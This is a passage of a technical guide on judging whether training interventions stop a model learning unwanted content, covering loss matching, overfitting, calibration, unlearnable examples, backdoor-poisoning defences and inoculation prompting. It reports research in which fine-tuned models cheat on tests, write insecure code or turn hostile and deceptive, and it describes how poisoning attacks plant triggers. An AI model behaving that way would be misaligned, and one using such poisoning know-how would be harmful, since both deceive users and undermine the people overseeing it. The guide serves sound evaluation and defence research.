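With c = 2.70, this fraction is (3.00 − 2.62) / (3.38 − 2.62) = 0.38/0.76 = 0.50. General weakness accounted for 0.22 nats of the original 0.60-nat rise in adversarial loss. The other 0.38 nats is the distance between the intervened model and the control's curve, which is the loss version of effective robustness.

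The control rarely has a saved checkpoint whose clean loss exactly matches the intervened model's, but its adversarial loss at that point can be estimated by linear interpolation. For example, if the control had adversarial losses of 2.70 and 2.56 at clean losses of 2.74 and 2.67, its estimated adversarial loss at a clean loss of 2.70 is 2.62. If the intervened model has a lower clean loss than the control ever reached, the company can train the control for longer or use an earlier checkpoint of the intervened model.

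Matching gives almost the same answer as subtraction here only because the control's adversarial and clean losses change at similar rates in this part of training. Between clean losses of 2.52 and 2.70, its adversarial loss changes by 0.22 nats for 0.18 nats of clean loss, so k is about 1.2. Earlier in training, k is above 3, and subtraction would have left much more of the general weakness in the result.

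The matched share subtracts adversarial losses only from other adversarial losses, so it doesn't require a nat to be comparable across the two sets. However, an error in the measured clean loss would change the share. If the intervened model's true clean loss were 2.71, the control's matched loss would be about 2.64 and the share would fall to 0.48. The bootstrap should therefore resample the clean documents as well and repeat the matching each time.

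Shilov and colleagues matched their filtered Wikipedia models to the masked model in this way so that a retraining test would have fair starting points. Full training took 9,689 steps. They chose the weak filter's checkpoint at step 8,500 and the strict filter's at step 8,000. Both checkpoints had a slightly higher general loss than the masked model.

One objection to matched checkpoints is that they come from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high, while the intervened model has finished training. Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoided this problem by using only finished runs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints because they couldn't afford thousands of separate runs, and found that two different learning-rate schedules gave the same curve. If the company can afford it, a shorter control run whose learning-rate schedule ends at a clean loss of 2.70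 would settle the question.

A more serious objection is that an intervention may do damage that doesn't resemble undertraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied only conventional training, and they cite work in which deepening a model in stages changed how one loss related to another. Deleting part of a network might worsen its predictions of rare words more than common ones, which would raise the loss on slang-filled abuse even if the model had learned the abuse well. Matching models on clean loss would then wrongly count the extra rise as prevented learning.

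To check for this, the company could run the same intervention with shuffled labels, so that it no longer targets abuse. Suppose the shuffled version has a clean loss of 2.70 and an adversarial loss of 2.75. The control's checkpoint with the same clean loss has an adversarial loss of 2.62, so at least 0.13 nats of the apparent effect could come from how the intervention damages the model.

The company should also report the uncorrected losses. Taori and colleagues recommend something similar, because a model can be above the line and still be worse in absolute terms. On a test using the worst frames from short stretches of video, models trained to resist tiny changes to images scored 6.7 percentage points higher on average than the line predicted. But among models with one common architecture, such training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. Similarly, an intervened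 model that trained for longer than the control could be well above the control's curve and still predict abuse better than the control. A developer worried about what the model can do needs its actual adversarial loss, because the matched share measures how selective the intervention was.

### When related subjects get worse too

A model that never learned biology will be somewhat worse at medicine even if it is otherwise undamaged, so counting the whole rise in loss on related subjects as damage would penalise an intervention for successfully preventing learning.

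Shilov and colleagues measured these effects with the same compute penalties they used for biology. A negative penalty means an ordinary model would need more compute than the control to reach the same loss.

| Test set | Weak filter | Selective gradient masking | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related subjects (medicine, chemistry, earth and environment) | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General subjects (culture, geography, history and society) | −10% | 5% | −15% |

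The weak filter's 7% penalty shows how much the articles labelled as biology had helped with neighbouring subjects. The researchers expect a perfect filter to have a larger penalty, because it would also remove the biology inside articles on other subjects. The strict filter's 67% penalty arose mostly because that filter also removed articles on those neighbouring subjects.

The filters' penalties on general subjects are negative because the filtered models used the freed training steps for more text about other subjects. The extra text may not fully explain the result, since the weakly filtered model got only about 4% more of it. Some of the 10% may come from network capacity no longer used for biology, or from error in a curve fitted to only four models.

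On general subjects, masking has a compute penalty of about 5% relative to the unfiltered control (the researchers also give it as 6%). The penalty is larger for a developer choosing between masking and weak filtering. The masked model performs like an ordinary model trained with 95% of the control's compute, and the weakly filtered model performs like one trained with 110%, so masking's equivalent compute is about 14% lower than the weak filter's.

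Masking's 38% penalty on related subjects is harder to interpret. General weakness probably explains only a small part of it, since the penalty on general subjects is 5%. Some of the rest may be legitimate spillover, if masking kept the model from learning the biology inside medical articles. But the reserved part of the network may have picked up ordinary medical knowledge, which was lost when the researchers deleted that part. Measuring loss separately on biological terms and on words like "hospital" or "dosage" in the medical articles would help tell these explanations apart.

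Spillover should be weaker for more distant subjects. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens slightly reduced performance on biology questions but had no effect on other science questions or on subjects outside science. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy experiment. They taught a model a rule linking words to colours, then reversed the rule only for words about positive emotions, and the model began to get every other category wrong. Adding a few correct examples from one of those categories usually restored its accuracy there, but recovery was slowest for negative emotions, which are the closest in meaning to positive ones.

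The company can use its reference model to estimate how much spillover to expect. Suppose the models have these losses on the related set, which contains polite replies to furious customers.

| Model | Loss on related set |
|---|---|
| Control, fully trained | 2.60 |
| Control at a clean loss of 2.70 | 2.77 |
| Intervened | 2.81 |
| Reference at a clean loss of 2.70 | 2.84 |

The intervened model's related loss is 0.21 nats above the fully trained control's, but almost none of this gap is collateral damage. General weakness accounts for 0.17 nats. A model that never saw any abuse would have a related loss another 0.07 nats higher, and because the intervention prevented about half of the learning, about half of that 0.07 is legitimate spillover.

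Matching models by their loss on related text usually overcorrects, because legitimate spillover raises that loss. The control's matched checkpoint would then come from too early in training, and the comparison would understate how much learning the method prevented. Even on this stricter comparison, Shilov and colleagues found that selective gradient masking gave a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on the related subjects.

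## Reading loss over the course of training

The company trained its models for three epochs (passes through the transcripts). If it had trained the control for eight, the model might have nearly memorized the individual transcripts and become worse at predicting new ones. Here are some invented losses on abusive transcripts.

| Model | Transcripts used in training | Held-out transcripts |
|---|---|---|
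| Control, 3 epochs | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Control, 8 epochs | 0.60 | 3.05 |
| Intervened, 3 epochs | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Clean-only reference | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The eight-epoch control had no intervention. But if we compared its held-out loss with the three-epoch control's, its share of learning prevented would be 0.65/0.80, or 0.81, which is higher than the real intervention's 0.75.

### Memorising examples and learning the class

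The mistake is visible in the loss on the training transcripts. Applying the same formula to those losses gives the intervened model a share of 0.67/0.95, or 0.71, which is close to its held-out share. The eight-epoch control gets −1.7 because it learned far more about the training transcripts themselves than the three-epoch control did.

The reference model trained on neither set of abusive transcripts, so its equal losses on the two sets show that they are equally hard to predict.

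In the next table, "low" means close to the loss of a control that learned the class, and "high" means close to or above the reference's loss.

| Loss on adversarial training examples | Held-out adversarial loss | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model learned the class, so the intervention failed |
| High | High | The model learned little from the adversarial data, because the intervention worked or because the model is weak in general |
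| Low | High | The model memorised the examples, and may or may not have learned the class as well |
| High | Low | The measurement is probably at fault, for example because the held-out set is easier |

Memorisation can itself be a failure. If the adversarial documents are instructions for making a weapon, a model that can recite them is dangerous even if it is bad at predicting new documents on the subject.

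Both losses should be measured on the finished model under the same conditions. The loss recorded during training is unsuitable because the model was still changing and the intervention may have been active. In selective gradient masking, for example, the reserved part of the network helps predict the Spanish stories during training, so the recorded loss could be low even if the part kept after training had learned no Spanish.

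How soon a model starts memorising depends on how often its data repeat. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), held-out loss fell steadily when models went through their data 4 times, but after 128 passes, the models trained mainly to predict the next token had clearly overfitted. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary language models for 96 epochs on one billion tokens and found more overfitting at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Adversarial text is often a small part of the training data, so the model may start to overfit to it while clean loss is still falling.

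A model can memorise its training examples and still learn something general from them. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to reasoning problems. One version trained for 128 epochs on 400 solutions and another for one epoch on 51,200, so both had the same number of updates. The first scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests, and its improvement levelled off only once it had fully memorised the 400 solutions. A model that has memorised a few hundred abusive transcripts could likewise have become thoroughly abusive.

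### Overconfidence

Held-out loss can rise while a model gets better at choosing the right answer. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a later checkpoint can choose correctly more often than an earlier one from the same training run and still have a higher loss.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 90% | 92% |
| Probability of the right answer on those questions | 0.9 | 0.99 |
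| Probability of the right answer on the other questions | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Loss | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The losses come from these sums:

earlier: 0.90 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.10 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

later: 0.92 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.08 × (−ln 0.001) = 0.009 + 0.553 ≈ 0.56

The later checkpoint gets fewer questions wrong, but it assigns such high probability to its wrong answers that 8% of the questions account for almost all of its loss.

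Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. Test loss and test error both dropped when the researchers cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Test loss then rose again while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

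Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the model turns the logits into probabilities:

p(item i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident but doesn't change how it ranks the answers, so accuracy stays the same. One chooses the T that minimizes loss on held-out data. For the later checkpoint, the best T is about 2.35, which lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.88 on the questions the model gets right and raises it from 0.001 to 0.05 on the others. The loss falls from 0.56 to 0.36. The earlier checkpoint needs no correction, because it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time.

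Overconfidence therefore explains 0.20 of the 0.24-nat rise in loss. Adjusting the temperature doesn't remove the rest because the later checkpoint is even more confident when it is wrong (0.999) than when it is right (0.99), and a single temperature can't correct both. If the later checkpoint had been 99% confident in every answer, the best temperature would have lowered its loss to 0.28, below the earlier checkpoint's.

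The company can do the same with its transcripts by fitting one temperature per model on abusive transcripts outside the test set and reporting the loss before and after scaling. Unlike logit calibration, this can't teach the model which words are common in abuse. Accuracy here is how often the model's top prediction is the actual next token. If an intervened model's adversarial loss rises late in training but its accuracy doesn't fall, and temperature scaling removes most of the rise, the model probably hasn't lost what it learned about abuse.

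Large language models can need a strong correction for overconfidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found that the best scaling temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any model's rates of misses and false alarms. Training can cause such overconfidence even as it improves accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but worsened calibration error by 13.1%.

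Several recent fine-tuning experiments also found that held-out loss and performance moved in different directions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained language models to carry out multi-step tasks by imitating a stronger model. In 10 of 11 runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy on mathematics and programming problems rose until about the fifth epoch.

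A classifier's score can improve slightly after its held-out loss reaches its minimum. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a classifier of Turkish text had its lowest held-out loss at epoch 4 and its best score at epoch 15, but the score had changed little since the early epochs.

Ni and colleagues suggest how a model's loss can rise without its accuracy falling. They trained a one-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions during training. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on the correct answers but rose faster on the wrong ones, so its preference for the correct answers kept growing. The company could check for the same pattern by measuring the model's loss on an abusive and a polite reply to the same customer. If both losses rise but the loss on the polite reply rises faster, the model's preference has shifted towards the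 abusive reply even though its adversarial loss went up.

Still, not every late rise in loss is harmless overconfidence. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), held-out loss began to rise after about two epochs, and scores on the trained task stopped improving. The models also became worse at following instructions. One 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) did find that task scores improved with more epochs while held-out loss rose, but the models with higher loss gained less from later reinforcement learning, a weakness that their earlier task scores had not shown.

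A falling loss can also be misleading. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on people's online comments to predict what position each person would take. One epoch lowered held-out loss from 4.35 to 2.51 nats. But the best checkpoints from three runs were correct only 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the original model, partly because the fine-tuned models more often gave unusable answers. A drop in adversarial loss could likewise come mostly from learning the vocabulary and style of abusive transcripts.

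### Robust overfitting

Research on image classifiers shows how much a held-out result can depend on when training stops. Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier resist tiny changes to its input. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the changed image. The researchers therefore want the model to learn to classify the altered images correctly.

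Fitting the altered training images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), a classifier given adversarial training classified every training image correctly but only 45.8% of altered test images. An ordinary classifier, which also had perfect training accuracy, classified 3.5% of the altered test images correctly.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that performance on altered test images gets worse late in training. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on these images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on altered training images kept falling. The paper calls this **robust overfitting** and reports it on other image datasets too.

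| Image collection | Lowest error on altered test images | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Measuring only the finished ImageNet model would suggest that it had learned much less about altered images than it had at its best. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate more gradually. This smoothed the error curves, but the error still rose late in training and never fell as low as it did with a sudden cut.

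This also changed how researchers should compare training methods. TRADES, then a leading method, had a published error rate of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, measured at an early checkpoint. This seemed a large improvement on basic adversarial training, but basic adversarial training did just as well when Rice and colleagues stopped it early too. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Their best error rates are slightly too low because they used the test images to choose the checkpoints.

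### Unlearnable examples

The opposite problem arises with unlearnable examples, which are images with faint noise added that is meant to keep models from learning from them. *Unlearnable Examples* generated the noise by alternating between training a classifier for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower the classifier's loss, until the classifier made almost no errors. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range. A new classifier trained on the noisy CIFAR-10 images got 19.9% of clean test images right, compared with 94.8% for one trained on the originals and 10% for random guessing.

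Adding the same random noise to every image in a class also made the trained networks of little use, but only after about epoch 15, so anyone who stopped training by then could defeat the protection. Noise designed to increase the classifier's loss had a similar weakness, with test accuracy reaching 50% before it fell. The loss-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, which is much better evidence of protection than a low final score.

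Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, asked whether poor test accuracy meant that networks had learned nothing useful. They trained networks on protected images for 60 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They froze all of each checkpoint except its last layer, which uses the internal features to choose a class, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. As a baseline, they did the same with an untrained network, whose features are random.

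Here are some of their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of clean test images classified correctly. The middle column gives the accuracy at the best checkpoint for each kind of noise.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | – | 36.0 | – |
| Loss-maximising noise | 8.0 | 70.0 | 85.3 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.0 | 66.8 | 86.4 |
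| Loss-minimising noise, separate for each image | 24.6 | 39.6 | 85.6 |
| Loss-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.5 | 34.1 | 85.6 |
| Clean images | 94.4 | – | 87.2 |

With loss-maximising noise, the network did worse than guessing after ordinary training, but its features could still be used to reach 70% accuracy. Six of the eleven kinds of protection tested left features that gave accuracy at least ten percentage points higher than random features did. In these cases, poor final accuracy overstated the protection. With random noise, useful features appeared in the first epochs and later training spoiled them, so testing only the final checkpoint would have missed them. With loss-maximising noise, the features kept improving until the end of training.

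The loss-minimising noise from *Unlearnable Examples* did much better on this test. Features learned with separate noise for each image were only 3.6 points better than random ones, and some of that advantage could come from picking the best of 60 checkpoints. Features learned with one noise pattern per class were slightly worse than random.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report that every protected dataset led to a lower loss than the untrained baseline, and take this as further evidence of useful features. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies. The baseline chose the right class 36% of the time, but its loss was 2.38 nats, worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability, which suggests it was overconfident. Features from the per-class version of the loss-minimising noise had a lower loss than the baseline, 2.04 nats, but also a lower accuracy.

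Even on images protected with the loss-minimising noise, adversarial training reached accuracy close to the 87.2% it achieved on clean images. The protected images therefore still contained the information that ordinary training had failed to extract. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* proposed a new noise intended to withstand adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed the training settings and reached 87.1% on images protected with it.

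The protection also depends on the starting model. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that existing methods protect images far less well when training starts from a pretrained network, because the network already has features that filter out the noise. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), loss-minimising noise kept accuracy down to 18.5% when training started from scratch, but all the methods tested failed badly when the early layers were pretrained and frozen. An intervention that works on a randomly initialised model may therefore fail in fine-tuning.

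### Adversarial and clean examples can have different learning speeds

Even without overfitting, the result can depend on when training stops if a model learns the adversarial class at a different rate than it learns the clean data. Suppose the company tries another intervention that delays the learning of abuse without affecting clean loss. The table gives invented adversarial losses.

| Epoch | Control | Delayed model | Clean-only reference | Share prevented |
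|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 3.38 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.88 | 3.30 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 0.01 |

If the company stopped training after one epoch, it would report that the intervention had prevented most of the learning, but after four epochs it would report no effect. Matching the models on clean loss wouldn't help, because the intervention doesn't change how fast the model learns from polite transcripts.

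The best evidence for such differences in speed comes from backdoor attacks on image classifiers. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to some training images so that the trained model will misclassify any image containing it. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, recorded the loss on each training image after every epoch. Depending on the attack, the model learned the poisoned images faster or more slowly than the clean ones. In the Narcissus attack, the poisoned images had a higher loss than the clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that, so comparisons at epoch 5 and epoch 20 would have given opposite results.

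The speed of learning also depended on how many images the attacker had poisoned. When the attack blended random noise into the images, the poisoned images were harder to learn than clean ones if there were few of them, but easier if there were more. An experimenter who changes the proportion of adversarial data may therefore also need to change when to measure the loss.

Alex and colleagues used these differences to build a defence called BaDLoss:

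1. Train a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs and record the loss on every image after each epoch.
2. Compare each image's series of losses with those of 250 images known to be clean, and compute its average distance from the 50 most similar series.
3. Remove the 40% of images with the largest distances.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, with one attack at a time, the attacks succeeded on average 79.2% of the time without a defence and 4.0% with BaDLoss. They succeeded 81.3% of the time with Anti-Backdoor Learning, an earlier defence that looks for images with unusually low loss after a few epochs. This supports following the loss throughout training, but the two defences also differ in what they do with suspicious images. BaDLoss removes far more images than the attacker poisoned, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 85.1%.

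These experiments measured loss on training images, so they show how fast a model fits poisoned examples but not how soon it can predict new ones. The company still needs to track its own held-out losses.

### When to stop and what to report

The company should fix its stopping rule before it sees any adversarial losses. Otherwise it could try many checkpoints and report the one that makes the intervention look best. Two reasonable rules are to stop at the lowest loss on a set of polite transcripts kept for this purpose, separate from the clean test set, or to train for a fixed number of steps. Every model should follow the same rule, although under the first rule they may stop at different steps.

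An evaluation should plot both held-out losses at every checkpoint for the control, the intervened model and the reference, along with the loss on a sample of the adversarial training examples. Checkpoints should be closest together early in training, when the losses change fastest. The delayed model's adversarial loss would still be falling steeply at the end of epoch 2, a clear sign that a result from that point might not last.

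The company should report both the final adversarial loss and the lowest one from the run. Suppose an intervened model's adversarial loss drops to 2.60 in the second epoch and then climbs to 3.00. Its final share is 0.75, but its share at the lowest loss is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so by then the model had learned most of what the control learned about predicting abuse. The later rise could be due to overconfidence, memorisation or actual forgetting, which accuracy and temperature scaling can help tell apart. Because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low, the company should use half of its held-out documents to find the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the other half to measure that checkpoint's loss.

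Finally, the company should repeat the experiment with different numbers of epochs and different learning rates. It might train for one, two, four and eight epochs, each at the usual learning rate, half that rate and double it. Each run needs its own learning-rate schedule. Training all three models at each setting takes 36 runs, which is practical for fine-tuning a small model but rarely for pretraining. In pretraining, the company could instead train the control and the intervened model well past the planned stopping point, which would at least reveal a delay in learning.

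If the share stays near 0.75 across these runs, the stopping point did not produce the result. If it falls towards zero with more epochs or a higher learning rate, the intervention mainly slowed learning. At settings where the control overfits, its held-out loss may climb so close to the reference's that the share is unreliable. The company should then check how well each model predicts the adversarial examples it trained on.

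## Testing whether the learning is tied to the training context

Suppose the company's intervention was to add the line "You are an agent who insults customters" to every training transcript and to leave it out when measuring the losses. The loss of 3.00 nats on abusive transcripts might then mean only that the model learned to expect abuse after that line. If so, putting the line back during measurement would drop the loss close to the control's 2.40.

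Matching checkpoints or training for longer would not reveal this, because all of those losses are measured without the line. The same problem arises with any intervention that adds something during training, whether text or a vector inside the network, and removes it afterwards. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly when the pattern is present than on a variety of prompts that lack it.

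### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts but leaves the training replies unchanged. At test time, Wichers and colleagues sometimes replaced the request with an instruction to behave well.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea on two easily recognised traits. They had a language model rewrite worked solutions to school maths problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 learned both traits and showed them in unrelated conversations.

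The researchers repeated the training with the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) "You always speak in Spanish." For testing, they removed this prompt, sampled replies to 100 general questions, and had another model give each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for Spanish and one for capitals. A score above 50 counted as showing the trait. The inoculated model almost always replied in English and still often used capitals, though less often than without inoculation. Training with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." had the reverse effect, and the model replied in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

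They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, but the result depended on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, 35% of replies were in capitalised English when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Adding "Be concise." raised this to 75%. Neither prompt mentions language or capitals, so a single neutral test prompt can give a poor estimate of what a model has learned.

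Tan and colleagues also took a measurement close to held-out loss. For ten questions with one-word answers, they tracked the log-probabilities of the capitalised English answer and the Spanish answer during training, such as "WATER" and "Agua" for the common word for H2O. With Spanish inoculated, the probability of the English answers soon approached 1, while the probability of the Spanish answers levelled off. The prompt in these tests was "Respond with a single word", so the curves don't measure how much Spanish the model had learned to produce when given the inoculation prompt.

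Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the first word of a Spanish reply has a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after "You always speak in Spanish." The gradient of −ln p with respect to that word's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.999 after the ordinary prompt and 0.1 after the Spanish instruction.

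If this is right, prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four experiments, on cheating programs, flattery in maths, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxic replies. But in a fifth experiment, the prompts worked as inoculations even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective.

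### Training with arbitrary prompts

An irrelevant prompt gives a direct test for conditional learning. Suppose a model trains with the sentence "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" before every conversation and shows less of a trait when the sentence is removed. The sentence is unrelated to the trait, so it can't have made the trait less surprising during training, and the change of context must have caused the drop.

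Riché and Warncke ran this test in seven set-ups based on the two inoculation papers. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, up to several thousand, so that the model could not tie its learning to one fixed string. The table gives their ratings of the evidence.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | A fixed inoculation prompt suppresses wanted and unwanted traits | Paraphrases restore some of the wanted trait |
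|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Harmless cheating on tasks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programs that cheat on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic replies in debates | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

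The first set-up used about 10,000 training replies meant to be both French and playful, and inoculated against playfulness. A single fixed prompt suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. With thousands of paraphrases of the prompt, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. In most other set-ups, the unwanted trait came back too. With insecure code, paraphrasing removed all protection against broader misbehaviour.

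By contrast, irrelevant prompts made the Spanish and capitals traits carry over better to new conversations. The researchers did not explain why.

Even switching between two ordinary system prompts can change how much of the learned behavior appears. When Riché and Warncke trained a model on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant.", it misbehaved much less than when the training and test prompts were the same. If the intervened model switches prompts between training and testing but the control doesn't, the switch may account for part of the difference between them.

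They conclude that conditional learning accounts for part of inoculation's effect in at least some cases, and that the size of this part depends strongly on the set-up. They could not determine how large it was, and they trained only one model per condition. They also think that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine.

Paraphrasing the inoculation prompt doesn't show how much of the learning is tied to the training context either, because it may also weaken genuine inoculation. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies and had another model score its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil". The score was 1.7 with one fixed inoculation prompt and about 92 with no inoculation. When they drew a prompt at random for each example, the score was 31.6 with a pool of three prompts and 75.7 with a pool of ten. Varying the prompt may have raised the score by removing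 a link between the behavior and one fixed string, or by making the request less consistent from one training step to the next.

Riché and Warncke describe another way to misread a result. If the prompt asks for exactly what the training replies contain, the model may already predict them well and have little left to learn. The trained model then does badly on both traits without the prompt because training barely changed it. Comparing it with the starting model can reveal this, since the two would have similar losses in every context.

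### Why context is not the whole explanation

A model can keep the wanted skill after the training prompt is removed, which shouldn't happen if inoculation merely tied everything to that prompt. Models fine-tuned on insecure code often become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and tested it without the prompt. It still wrote highly insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions.

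This is good evidence against a pure context effect, but the coding questions resembled the training data while the general questions were on unrelated topics, so a change of context could weaken the broader behaviour first. This happened in Riché and Warncke's medical set-up, where an irrelevant prompt about a chess player partly suppressed the broad misalignment but left the bad medical advice intact.

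A placebo prompt gives firmer evidence. Tan and colleagues reduced misalignment with one prompt that told the model that it writes code for users and that its code often has a subtle error. A placebo with almost the same wording, which instead told the model that users often ask for code, didn't reduce it. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than real inoculation prompts.

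In the coding experiment of Wichers and colleagues, every training program cheated. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts still solved more problems correctly than the starting model, and they could do so without the training prompt. The researchers suggest that these models learned Python and how to follow instructions from the cheating programs.

Tan and colleagues also found that whether a prompt confined learning to the training context depended on what the model already associated with that prompt. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to reply in German after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on German replies. When this second stage used an ordinary assistant prompt, the model began replying in German after "You are Bob." too. When it used "You are Alice.", the model kept replying in Spanish after "You are Bob." But when they skipped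 the first stage, fine-tuning with "You are Alice." no longer stopped the German from spreading to the Bob prompt. The string was equally distinctive both times, so the difference came from the model's existing link between Alice and German.

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait, since some prompts can bring it out. Even the prompt "You write secure code." sometimes brought it out in the insecure-code model, although the training data contained insecure code.

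### Preventative steering

Preventative steering temporarily adds a vector v instead of a prompt. To get an "evil" vector, Grant and colleagues asked the model a set of questions twice, once with a prompt telling it to be evil and once with one telling it to be helpful. They had another model score how evil each answer was, and computed v only from pairs in which the answer given under the evil prompt scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. During fine-tuning, they added v to the output of the twentieth of the model's 28 blocks at every token.

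Both methods can be made stronger or weaker, so a fair comparison needs equal side effects. The researchers rewrote the evil replies in capitals and adjusted each method until the model still learned about half as much capitalisation as an undefended one. They settled on a strength of 2 for steering and three alternating prompts for inoculation. With these settings and the original replies, the evil scores were 33.3 for steering and 31.6 for inoculation, compared with 91.7 for the undefended model.

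Arbitrary additions barely lowered the score. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 98% of its undefended level, and single prompts made of random or neutral sentences lowered it to 97% and 95%, respectively. Prompts asking for flattery lowered it to 66% on average, although the effect varied widely between prompts.

Grant and colleagues trained every model with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default prompt instead, they still found conditional learning. The evil scores changed as follows.

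| Model | Training system prompt | Different system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.6 | 1.2 |

Steering prevented 64% of the trait with the first prompt and 94% with the second, relative to the undefended model. An evaluator who tried only the second prompt would have missed most of what the steered model had learned. Steering adds no text to the prompt, so the evaluator needs to vary the ordinary prompt as well as test with the steering vector added back.

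### What happens to the loss and the gradient

If both methods worked by making the trait less surprising, both should lower the loss on evil replies while they are active. Grant and colleagues measured this loss before any fine-tuning, counting only the reply tokens. They also computed the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. A positive cosine means that training would push the activations further towards evil, and a negative one means away from it. The cosines are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions.

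| Added to the model | Loss on evil replies (nats) | Cosine with the evil vector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 0.012 |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.36 | 0.002 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | 0.015 |
| Evil vector at strength 2 | 3.97 | −0.021 |

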